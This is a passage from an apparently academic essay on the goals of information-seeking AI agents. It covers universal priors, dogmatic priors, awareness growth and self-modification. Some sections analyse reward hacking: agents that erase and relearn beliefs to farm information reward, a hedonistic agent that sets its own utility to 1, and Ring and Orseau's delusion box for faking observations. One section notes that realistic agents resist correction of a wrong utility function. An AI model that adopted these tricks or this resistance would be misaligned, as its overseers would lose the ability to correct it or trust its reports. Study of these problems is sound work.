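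$$\log_2\frac{\mu(h)}{\xi(h)}=\log_2\frac{w(\mu\mid h)}{w(\mu)}\;\le\;-\log_2 w(\mu)$$

The left-hand side is the agent's total surprisal minus the surprisal of someone who knew the true environment from the start. Suppose the unlabelled urn matches A, so every ball is red. An agent that began with even odds has a surprisal of 0.415 bits for the first ball, 0.263 for the second and 0.152 for the third. However many balls it draws, its total surprisal never exceeds $-\log_2\tfrac12 = 1$ bit.

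Information gain approaches the same limit. The relative entropy from the agent's original beliefs to its current ones is the average of $\log_2\big(w(\nu\mid h)/w(\nu)\big)$ over its hypotheses, weighted by its current beliefs. If the agent becomes certain of the true hypothesis $\mu$, this average equals $-\log_2 w(\mu)$. The gains from single observations may not add up to this relative entropy on a particular history, but they do on average over the histories the agent expects.

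If the weights are $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for environment $\nu$ in the agent's own language, then an agent in environment $\mu$ can learn at most $K(\mu)$ bits about it. In environment B, this limit is 100 bits for an agent that uses $U$ and 1 bit for an agent that uses $V$, although both would finish with the same knowledge. The invariance theorem still applies, so the two limits can't differ by more than the length of a translator between the languages.

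Before it has seen anything, the agent can't put a finite number on how much it expects to learn. The upper limit, averaged over its prior, is the prior's entropy. With weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, this entropy is infinite because the weights of complicated environments shrink too slowly, even though the total it learns in each environment is finite. The problem doesn't arise for agents with a finite lifetime, the kind Leike and Hutter considered in their work on computability.

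### Languages that stop an agent from exploring

A bad choice of language can do permanent damage to AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ and any computable policy, for example always doing nothing. They then construct an extra environment $\nu$, which behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to "hell", where its reward is zero forever. The new prior is

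$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so no observation can move weight from one to the other. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, hell keeps about 99 percent of the weight for as long as the agent obeys. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most 0.0099 from disobeying. It obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from the policy, and so never learns that disobeying would not have led to hell. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect dogmatic. Under one such prior, AIXI would earn a point on only a third of the bits in a prediction task where random guessing would earn a point on half.

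The language behind this prior is close to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a translator that runs ordinary programs in the bad language needs only 7 bits when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, which takes little space if the policy is simple. A change this small barely affects Kolmogorov complexity, but AIXI may never take an exploratory action again. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and that the language also affects an agent's score on a measure of intelligence that averages its rewards over all computable environments. In some languages, doing nothing scores very close to the maximum on this measure.

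The same threat wouldn't stop KL-KSA. The two parts of the prior disagree about what happens after the agent disobeys, so disobeying is an experiment. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, finding out whether hell is real would provide up to 0.08 bits of information, and this value doesn't fall while the agent obeys. A policy can keep providing reward forever, but the ceiling prevents it from providing information forever. The agent would learn nothing in hell, so KL-KSA has a reason to learn most of what it can by obeying first, but eventually disobedience is the best experiment left. This fits the general results of Orseau and colleagues, whose agent works with any countable set of hypotheses and any prior over them. Leike and Hutter suggest fixing AIXI by adding an exploration component similar to a knowledge-seeking agent.

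A bad language can still delay KL-KSA's learning. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about what is behind a door and have equal weights, so the agent expects to gain 1 bit of information by opening it. In a language that makes one of the hypotheses 20 bits longer, the expected gain falls to about 0.00002 bits. The agent will then leave the door until it has learned nearly everything else, and if its lifetime is finite, it may never open it.

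Leike and Hutter's other construction, for agents that live for a fixed number of steps $m$, does affect knowledge seekers. Every program in the language begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions, swapping left and right at some steps and not at others. Averaged over all possible scramblings, every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of observations, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one action to another. The same is true of an entropy seeker, because its goal depends only on that distribution, and of KL-KSA if its hypotheses are deterministic programs, because its expected information gain then equals the entropy. The language is contrived, with no program shorter than $m$ bits. Leike and Hutter regard both of their bad languages as unnatural, but it is difficult to say what makes a language natural.

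### The search for a natural language

The most ambitious attempt is Markus Müller's "Stationary Algorithmic Probability" (2010), which tries to rank languages by how easily others can simulate them. Each language corresponds to a universal computer, which can simulate another if given the right translator. A computer fed with random bits is more likely to receive a short translator than a long one, and this gives a probability of moving from each computer to each other one. If this process settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would be a natural set of weights. Contrived computers would get little weight because they are hard to simulate. But no such stationary distribution exists, as Leike and Hutter report.

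A more modest proposal would allow only languages that have short translators to and from some reference language. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language. The proposal also doesn't obviously exclude the dogmatic languages, since the translators can be short in both directions when the policy is simple. People could agree to reject any language with a built-in punishment for disobedience, which would probably deal with the worst cases. That still wouldn't settle which box of tunes to open, because two reasonable languages can easily differ by 4 bits.

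### Convergence with experience

The best defence of universal priors is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. An agent's total excess surprisal has a finite ceiling, so its excess surprisal per observation must shrink towards zero, whichever language it started with. An agent predicting a deterministic sequence of bits makes at most about as many mistakes as the sequence's complexity, so changing the language adds or removes only a limited number of mistakes. Aslanides notes that a Bayesian learner that only observes can overcome any bias in a universal prior, given enough data.

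This defence succeeds for prediction, but an information goal depends on what the agent doesn't yet know. Suppose two agents watch the same draws from an unlabelled urn that matches A. One started with a probability of 0.5 for A and the other with 0.1. The second agent's language could produce this difference by making the program for A about 3 bits longer.

| Red balls drawn so far | Probability of red next, started at 0.5 | Probability of red next, started at 0.1 | Expected gain (bits), started at 0.5 | Expected gain (bits), started at 0.1 |
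|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.311 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.890 | 0.083 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.9956 | 0.0051 | 0.0317 |
| 20 | 0.9999995 | 0.9999957 | 0.0000097 | 0.000074 |

After ten draws, the agents' predictions differ by less than half a percentage point, but the second agent expects about six times as much information from the next ball as the first does. With more draws, the predictions converge as both expected amounts of information fall to zero, but the ratio between those amounts rises towards nine.

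An agent's choice between experiments depends on the ratio. Suppose two such urns, X and Y, have each produced ten red balls. One agent started with a probability of 0.5 for A at urn X and 0.1 at urn Y, and the other started with 0.1 at X and 0.5 at Y. The two agents now make almost the same predictions about both urns, but the first draws next from Y and the second from X.

Only a few hundredths of a bit are at stake in this disagreement. It eventually has no effect on an agent that also has a task to do, or that stops exploring below a fixed threshold. An agent that wants only information has no other basis for choosing, so the language can affect what it does for as long as it acts.

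Convergence also requires the agents to see the same data. Agents that choose their own experiments may see different data, because a difference in language can lead them to draw from different urns from the start. The dogmatic AIXI is an extreme example because it only ever sees the results of one policy.

### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program that needs a trillion years counts as an explanation, although no real agent could use it. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited time. They consider only probability models that a computer can sample from and evaluate within $T$ steps, and choose the model $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model's own length and the data encoded with it:

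$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

The length of this model, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can find. The expected length of the encoded data, $H_T(X)=\mathbb E[-\log_2 P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to the observer. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

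Both quantities depend on the data, the observer's time limit and the language. The invariance theorem doesn't carry over directly, because a program that translates between languages takes time to run.

One of their experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes only 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row, and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of results:

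| Rule | What the language models learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Nearly perfect prediction, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Almost nothing | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Steady improvement with more training | Medium | High |

An observer with unlimited time would run the rule and find all three equally simple. The differences come from what the language models could work out with the computing power they had.

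The numbers also depend on the measurement method. Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the network's error on each new batch of data exceeds its final error. This sum is close to a running total of compression progress. It is typically several times larger than the value from their more rigorous method, though both methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order by how much structure they have.

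### A million bits from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptography relies on such generators, although nobody has proved that they exist. Suppose a device uses one to print a million bits from a 128-bit seed.

| | Observer with limited time | Observer with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
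| Time-bounded entropy | About 1,000,000 bits | 128 bits |
| Epiplexity | Close to zero | About the length of the generator's program |

The middle column follows a theorem of Finzi and colleagues. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single seed length, but trying every 128-bit seed is still impractical. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ of them, and an agent that tested a billion billion every second would need roughly ten trillion years. For that agent the output is noise, even if it knows how the generator works. With unlimited time, an agent could find the seed from the first few hundred bits of output and predict the rest.

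Limited computing power also weakens the result that information gain survives any invertible change of variable, because that result assumes the agent can undo the change. Encryption is invertible, but an agent without the key may learn nothing from an encrypted record of which balls came out of an urn, even if it would learn plenty from the plain text. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result for one-way permutations, which are easy to compute and, if they exist, practically impossible to reverse. For a limited observer, unlike an ideal one, the total entropy of an input and its output depends on which it sees first, because it can easily compute the output from the input but can't easily guess the input from the output.

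### What an upgrade does to the goal

Suppose an agent has recorded the device's million bits and then gains enough computing power to find the seed. If the generator's program is 5,000 bits long, the agent can compress the record from 1,000,000 bits to 5,128. An agent with Schmidhuber's goal receives a reward of nearly 995,000 bits without making a new observation. If it expected the upgrade, it had a reason to stockpile pseudorandom data beforehand. KL-KSA receives no reward from the upgrade because it gains information only from observations.

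The upgrade can reverse the choices of an agent whose goal is based on surprise. Suppose the agent can watch either the device or a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Before the upgrade, each bit from the device has an entropy of 1 bit and each coin toss has 0.47 bits, so an entropy seeker watches the device and a surprise avoider watches the coin. After the upgrade, the device's entropy is zero and the coin's is still 0.47 bits, so the entropy seeker watches the coin and the surprise avoider watches the device.

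A defender could say that this is ordinary learning, like finding out that a bridge is closed. The agent has discovered that the device is predictable, and it should act on that. This seems partly right, but the upgrade changed more than the agent's expectations about the results of its actions. An agent that wants paperclips may find a better plan by thinking harder, but it still values a given number of paperclips as it did before. The entropy seeker used to give the device's next bit a value of 1 and now gives the same bit a value of 0.

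An agent that sought epiplexity would ignore the device before the upgrade, which seems sensible, but its ranking could change too. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict rule 54 after 64 steps. With modest computing power, the best models predicted the final row directly. They appeared to do this by learning about the patterns that travel along the row and their collisions. The estimated epiplexity rose with computing power at first. Past a certain threshold of computing power, models that worked out 16 successive stages did better. These models had probably learned the simple rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly.

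Finzi and colleagues consider such a drop unusual and expect natural data to reveal more structure as computing power grows. From published results on how language models improve with scale, they estimate that the epiplexity of text grows roughly as the 0.19 power of computing power while computing power is scarce. Ten times as much computing power would then reveal about 55 percent more structure in the same text. An agent that preferred studying the automaton to reading could therefore prefer reading after an upgrade, even though neither the text nor the automaton had changed.

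## What happens when the new model contains possibilities the old one could not express?

More computing power lets an agent work out more of what its hypotheses imply, but it doesn't give the agent new hypotheses. In a real ontological crisis, the new model contains things that the old one had no way to describe. For example, an agent whose hypotheses are all about classical atoms can't assign even a low probability to a quantum state, because none of its hypotheses can describe one.

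Bayes's rule can't add the missing hypotheses, because it only rescales the weights of those the agent already has. Karni and Vierø (2010) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism* that a Bayesian's universe can only shrink as evidence rules possibilities out. One of their examples is Columbus, who could plan for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a continent he had never imagined.

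De Blanc's agent faced a mild version of this problem when it learned that its corridor had a fifth cell, and it had to translate its utility function. An information-seeking agent has no utility function to translate, but its goal depends on probabilities, so it needs one for the new hypothesis.

### The information gained from a new idea

Suppose the agent believes, as before, that the unlabelled urn matches A (all red) or B (half red, half blue), with a probability of 1/2 each. Under both hypotheses, each draw is independent of the last. Before drawing a ball, the agent thinks of hypothesis C, that a mechanism in the urn hands out blue and red balls in turn, starting with blue. It now gives A and B probabilities of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. Three ways of measuring what it has gained give very different answers:

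| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Relative entropy from old beliefs to new, $D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$ | Infinite |
| The same with the beliefs swapped, $D(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})$ | 0.32 bits |
| Fall in entropy | −0.52 bits |

The information seeker KL-KSA uses the first measure, which is infinite here because C had probability zero in the old model. The agent can't represent having a new idea in that model, so it expects no gain from one. If a designer added a small probability of having a new idea, every action that might lead to one would have infinite expected value, and the agent couldn't rank those actions.

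Swapping the two sets of beliefs gives a finite number, which is the extra code length the agent would expect, by its old beliefs, from using the new ones. If the new hypothesis takes a share $c$ of the probability and the old ones shrink in proportion, this extra length is $-\log_2(1-c)$, whatever the new hypothesis is about. An agent rewarded for increasing it would do best to invent a hypothesis, true or not, and become nearly certain of it.

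The discovery is a loss by the last measure, because the agent now has to choose among three possibilities instead of two, which raises its entropy from 1 bit to 1.52 bits.

Relative entropy and the fall in entropy normally agree on average. If $w$ is the agent's old set of beliefs and $w'$ its new one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(w'\,\|\,w)\big]=H(w)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(w')\big]\qquad\text{if}\qquad \mathbb{E}[w']=w$$

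The condition is that the agent's beliefs after an observation, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its beliefs beforehand. Bayesian updating guarantees this. But the probability of C starts at zero and can only rise, so its average after the observation must be above zero if there is any chance that the agent will think of C. In that case, neither the condition nor the agreement holds.

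Retroactively giving C a small probability in the old model makes the gain finite, but its size then depends on a belief the agent never held. The gain is 0.62 bits if that probability was one in a hundred and 3.26 bits if it was one in a million.

Once KL-KSA has given C a probability, it can plan as usual with its three hypotheses. It expects 0.571 bits from its first draw, up from 0.311, so it now prefers the urn to an experiment worth 0.5 bits. If it had given C a probability below about 0.13, it would still prefer the 0.5-bit experiment. The goal is defined again, but its ranking of actions depends on the probability the agent gave C.

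### Rules for growing awareness

Philosophers and economists call this kind of change "awareness growth." Karni and Vierø build an agent's possible states from the acts and consequences it knows about. Each state specifies the consequence of every act, so two acts and two consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, the number rises to nine. If it discovers a third act instead, the number rises to eight, because each old state splits in two.

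Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that its attitude to known risks doesn't change, and that its preferences stay the same between acts that differ only in the old states. They prove that the old states must then keep their probability ratios, a rule called reverse Bayesianism. The step to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 follows this rule because A and B are still equally likely, but so would a step to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new possibilities receive. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine the prior either. This seems a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an information seeker, which has to assign a probability to the new possibilities each time it thinks of some.

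Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that even the ratios can reasonably change. Nineteenth-century physicists could already compare the hypothesis that everyone measures the same speed of light with the hypothesis that the result depends on the observer's motion. Becoming aware of special relativity, and then accepting it, changed their relative confidence in the two. In a more ordinary example, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. This possibility, which you hadn't considered, makes an affair less likely relative to their simply being good friends.

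A defender could split such cases into two steps, where the agent first adds the new idea without changing the old ratios and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing happens between the steps to prompt the learning. They conclude that no clear line separates the beliefs a discovery affects from those it doesn't. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that we need a theory of how the agent revises its set of possibilities before we can say how it should extend its beliefs to the revised set.

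In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew describes someone who thinks Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and who then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the probability that Jan is some kind of liberal at 1/3. Pettigrew thinks it is also reasonable to give each of the four positions 1/4, as the person would have done if they had known about all four from the start. Suppose an information seeker can ask either whether Jan is a liberal or whether Jan is a conservative. Under reverse Bayesianism, either question yields 0.918 bits on average, so the seeker has no preference. Under Pettigrew's alternative, asking about liberals yields 1 bit and asking about conservatives yields 0.811, so the seeker asks whether Jan is a liberal.

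Pettigrew also examines whether the usual arguments for Bayesian updating can settle how to respond to new possibilities. Six of these arguments support the same rule for responding to new evidence, but they support three different rules for responding to new awareness. One of the three rules permits any response, and another is implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new ideas much less than our response to new evidence.

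A full ontological crisis can also remove old possibilities, as when Tegmark's AI found that there were no souls. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended reverse Bayesianism to discoveries that rule out some of the old states. Relative entropy does even worse here, because it is infinite in both directions if the agent adds C and drops B, ending with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for C.

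Some philosophers would avoid this by assigning some probability to "something else" from the start. Steele and Stefánsson object that such a catch-all may be too abstract for the agent to understand, since it can't say what the catch-all contains. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson replies that the case against catch-alls fails, and that orthodox Bayesianism can treat every new idea as a refinement of possibilities the agent already had.

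Even if de Canson is right about belief, a catch-all doesn't suit KL-KSA well. KL-KSA's formula needs the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't provide any, so someone has to make them up. A catch-all also changes the value of the discovery. If the agent had given 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to "something else", and C took over all of the 0.2, the information gain would be zero. Without the catch-all, the gain would be infinite, so the value of the same idea depends on how the agent represented its earlier ignorance.

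### Two codes for one history

Compression progress handles this case better because it compares two code lengths for the same history rather than comparing the old hypotheses with the new ones. Newton's theory does not include curved spacetime, as Einstein's does, but an astronomer can still count how many bits it takes to record the planets' positions using each theory.

The same is true of the standard Bayesian score for a whole model, which is the surprisal of all the data under that model. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) splits this score into complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the relative entropy between the model's initial and final beliefs, so it uses only that model's parameters. Subtracting one model's score from another's gives the compression progress, excluding the bits needed to describe the models.

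Suppose the agent thinks of C only after drawing 20 balls, which alternated in color, starting with blue. Encoding the record takes 21 bits if A and B start with even odds, but only 2.3 bits if A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding C therefore saves 18.7 bits. If describing the mechanism takes 12 bits, the net saving is 6.7 bits. After only ten draws, adding C would have saved 8.7 bits, which is less than the 12 needed to describe the mechanism.

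An agent can't gain from a useless idea in this way. If the 20 balls had come out in no particular order, adding C would have made the record 0.32 bits longer, and the description would have added more bits. The 0.32 bits are the same increase that came from making room for C earlier.

The saving also depends much less on how the agent represented its earlier ignorance. If it had assigned a probability of 0.2 to a catch-all hypothesis that gave each colour a 50% chance, it would have saved 18.4 bits instead of 18.7.

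The old code could still fail if the history contained something to which the old model assigned zero probability, such as a green ball, because its surprisal would be infinite. But a practical compressor can always fall back on storing the raw data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that every string has a program that prints it and is only slightly longer than the string itself, so the old code length is always finite.

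*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a similar reward to train world models. After each training update, it adds up the changes in the model's prediction errors over every step the agent has taken so far. Each error is a distance between the predicted state and the actual one, so the states must keep the same description as well as the same history.

Compression progress isn't always a good guide to what is worth exploring. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a two-button environment in which an agent can earn the maximum total compression progress with a policy that misses available information. They fix the description language and the starting compressor before choosing the set of possible worlds, and leave open whether the result would hold if the compressor knew that set.

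### New sensors, lost records and future ideas

Comparing the old and new compressors requires a history that both can encode. An agent that acquires a thermometer has no temperatures in its old records, and its old compressor has no code for them. If the reward covers only the old sensors, the agent earns nothing for learning about temperature. If a designer gives the old compressor a default code for the readings, the reward depends on that default. For example, if the default is 8 bits per reading and the thermometer is stuck at one value, the agent can earn nearly 8,000 bits after 1,000 readings just by learning that the value never changes. Csaky allows an agent to control its own capacity for observation, so its designer would have to keep making this choice.

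An agent can also lose the reward by discarding data that its current model doesn't need. An agent choosing only between A and B doesn't need the order of the colours, so it might have kept only the totals, ten blue and ten red. When it later thinks of C, the order that would have supported C is gone. Adding C now saves 1.6 bits instead of 18.7, but describing C takes 12 bits. This may be the best argument for Schmidhuber's rule that the agent should store its entire raw history. He considers the rule realistic, and estimates that half of a human brain's storage could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second, a rate comparable to a film's.

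Planning is even harder. The agent can measure compression progress only after it has had a new idea, but to choose an experiment, it needs to know how much progress to expect. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make the same criticism of information gain and other measures of learning, which an agent can calculate only after it has done the work.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They consider how the length of the shortest program for some data falls as the program gets more time to run, and treat each drop as a breakthrough. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, and their experiments with three simple kinds of universal computer agree. An agent could therefore estimate that there is more to discover in a subject without knowing what it is. But the estimate depends on the agent's prior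 over data. One of the two priors they compare gives a quadratically larger expected discovery than the other from the same record of progress.

Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who anticipate discovering things they can't yet imagine. These agents assign a probability to such a discovery and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. This lets them plan, but the utility is an extra preference that the formulas for information gain and compression progress don't supply.

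### Listing the models in advance

If the trouble comes from hypotheses that had zero probability, the agent could start with more hypotheses. It could hold a prior over whole model structures and treat a change of model as ordinary learning. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) built such an agent in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. They added a term to expected free energy for the information the agent expects to gain about which model is right, alongside the existing terms for hidden states and parameters.

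They tested it on a game with three coloured balls. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It chooses a colour and finds out whether the choice was correct. It has to discover the rule that the centre ball shows where to look. If the centre ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the answer is the colour of the right ball.

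The agent starts with 81 candidate rules, a few of them duplicates. In each one, the colour of a ball in a particular position determines which ball has the correct colour. The agent adopts a rule once the odds in its favour reach about nine million to one. Friston and colleagues simulated 64 games for each version of the agent:

| Information the agent seeks | Average trials to find the rule | Average score (correct minus incorrect) |
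|---|---|---|
| Models, parameters and hidden states | 19.4 | 150 |
| Hidden states only | 28.5 | 89.2 |
| None | About half the games failed within 64 trials | 51 |

Seeking information clearly helped, but the averages don't show how much of the benefit came from the new term, because the second version lacks information gain about both models and parameters. In one game where Friston and colleagues removed only the new term, the agent still couldn't decide between two rules after 32 trials. In one of the 64 games, the full agent adopted the wrong rule after six trials. An agent with accurate odds would almost never adopt a wrong rule at odds of nine million to one, so this agent's odds were probably not very accurate.

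The agent chooses a rule from a list its designers supplied, rather than inventing one. There are 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze positions and choices, and if each could independently be correct or incorrect, there would be $2^{432}$ possible rules. Friston and colleagues reduced these to 81 by assuming that the rule had a particular symmetry. Choosing among 81 rules takes at most 6.3 bits of information, compared with 432 for the full set, so the designers supplied most of the answer. They also mention rules outside the list, such as one where a choice counts only while the agent is looking at the starting position. If the true rule were one of these, the agent could still become confident in a wrong one, because it compares the candidates only with each other. Friston and colleagues call the choice of candidates "an outstanding issue".

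An agent that can generate new possibilities doesn't need a complete list of them. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to visit four rewarded places in a maze in a repeating order. The places change from one block of trials to the next, but the order stays the same. The agent learns this order as an abstract pattern and then learns which place corresponds to each step. When none of its existing mappings fits a new maze, it can create another. This improves on a fixed list, but every new mapping still links abstract goals to places, so the agent can discover where the third reward is but not that the rewards depend on the time of day.

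The extreme form of this strategy is the universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer can express. C would then have had a positive probability from the start, so the information gain from confirming it would be finite. Schmidhuber describes an ideal agent that uses such a prior to plan for compression progress, but acknowledges that no computer could run it.

Even an ideal agent can have trouble with infinitely many hypotheses. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a positive prior probability, total expected information gain is higher for any strictly better exploration policy. One policy is strictly better than another if its records are enough to simulate what the other would have observed, but not the reverse. To show how this can fail with infinitely many worlds, they describe a machine with an alarm that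 rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that reveals nothing. The agent begins with 2 bits of uncertainty. If it plays, it still hears the alarm or a lengthening silence, and in the long run it gains the same 2 bits as it would by inspecting. An agent that cares only about its total gain therefore has no reason to inspect, although without inspecting it can never rule out a late ring. An agent that values early information more does inspect.

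A real agent with a universal prior would still face the original problem. It can compute with only some of the programs the prior covers, and the rest have no effect on its predictions or plans. If it hasn't found the program for C, the weight C has in theory doesn't help it choose an experiment. When it finds the program, the probability it actually uses for C jumps from zero to some positive number, and relative entropy again gives an infinite gain. Compression progress instead gives the number of bits the program saves on the agent's records.

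## Whose model counts when the agent can change itself?

Information gain and compression progress are both computed from the agent's own model, which a designer can specify in two ways. The first is to have the formula read its probabilities from a fixed place in memory, whatever they are about. The goal then needs no translation when the agent adopts new physics, but the agent may be able to change what is stored there. The second is to describe the model, for example as the beliefs of the machine making this decision. The agent then has to find whatever fits the description, so "me" and "my model" become objects in its ontology, as carbon atoms are for the diamond maker.

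### Forgetting and relearning

An instruction to maximise "my information" doesn't specify which model the agent should use to measure it. Under current scoring, the agent values future observations by how informative they would be under the model it holds now. Under later scoring, it uses whatever model it holds when each observation arrives. If the agent changes its beliefs only by Bayes's rule, the two methods give the same expected total.

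They differ once the agent can edit its beliefs. Suppose it lifts the lid of the unlabelled urn and sees only red balls. It started with even odds, so it gains 1 bit and is now certain that the urn matches A. It could then erase the memory, restore its even odds and lift the lid again. The table gives the value of doing this, in bits:

| How the agent scores its future | Erasing | Looking again | Total |
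|---|---|---|---|
| Current scoring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later scoring, counting only observations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later scoring, fall in entropy over every change of belief | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Later scoring, relative entropy over every change of belief | Infinite | 1 | Infinite |

Suppose the agent could also run a new experiment worth 0.5 bits. It would run the experiment under current scoring, or if it used the fall in entropy, which is how Leike defines information gain. Under the other two rules it would forget and relearn instead, and it could repeat the cycle forever. The ceiling on total learning no longer applies, because every erasure returns the true hypothesis to its original weight. The value in the last row is infinite because the agent had given B a probability of zero. If it had been 99.9 percent sure of A, erasing would still have scored 3.98 bits, since relative entropy is positive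 whether beliefs get better or worse.

The fall in entropy depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and the end, so the agent can get the same 1 bit by deleting hypothesis B without looking in the urn. A designer could block both tricks by rewarding only observations and penalizing any edit that raises entropy. But this rule would penalize the agent for having new ideas, because its entropy also rose when it thought of hypothesis C, the mechanism that hands out balls in turn.

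Compression progress has the same problem. If the agent is rewarded for improving its compressor but not penalized for making it worse, it can collect reward by repeatedly damaging the compressor and repairing it. If the penalty equals the number of bits lost, the cycle produces no net reward.

Current scoring avoids these tricks, but it ties the goal to a model the agent may later improve on. Suppose an upgrade would let the agent consider C and give it a probability of 0.2. Under later scoring, the upgrade nearly doubles the value of the first draw. Under current scoring, the upgrade has no value, so the agent would refuse it if installing it used up even one draw. But later scoring also rewards useless changes. An agent could gain 1 bit per coin toss just by switching from the fair-coin model to the one with eight fixed sequences.

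### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this choice for goals in general. In their model, each action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other picks the utility function or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use next. They compare three ways of valuing an action:

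| Agent | Value of an action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}]$ | Adopting a utility function that always equals 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}]$ | Self-modification doesn't affect the value, so the agent is indifferent to it |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}]$ | Every policy the agent adopts still acts optimally by its original utility function |

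Here $u_t$ and $u_{t+1}$ are the agent's present and next utility functions, $\pi$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ are its present and next policies, $V$ is the value of everything that follows, and $\gamma$ discounts later utility. The hedonistic agent judges each outcome by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but the ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, while the realistic agent predicts what its modified self will do.

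Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that it would then play worse chess. The ignorant agent might damage its own circuits, because it doesn't see that the damage would affect its later moves.

An information seeker with current scoring can be realistic in this sense. It would refuse to become an agent that keeps opening the same urn, because its present model predicts that such an agent would learn nothing. With later scoring, it resembles the hedonistic agent even if its utility function never changes. Everitt and colleagues mention a knowledge seeker whose utility is 1 minus the probability that its beliefs assign to its history. If the formula uses whatever beliefs the agent holds at the time, the agent can push its utility towards 1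 by adopting beliefs that make its history very improbable. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that self-modification doesn't change beliefs.

The theorem also requires the agent to start with an optimal policy and to know what each modification would do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails for imperfectly rational agents, whose performance can deteriorate exponentially. One of the imperfections it covers is an inaccurate model of the environment, which an agent normally has while it is still learning.

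Realistic agents have a drawback too. They resist correction if their designers gave them the wrong utility function. If a designer wants the agent's utility function to change as it learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. An information seeker with current scoring refuses to consider C for much the same reason.

### The delusion box

An agent may also be able to tamper with its observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At every step the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program, which can pass on the world's output unchanged or replace it with anything the agent likes. They compared four agents that had already discovered the box:

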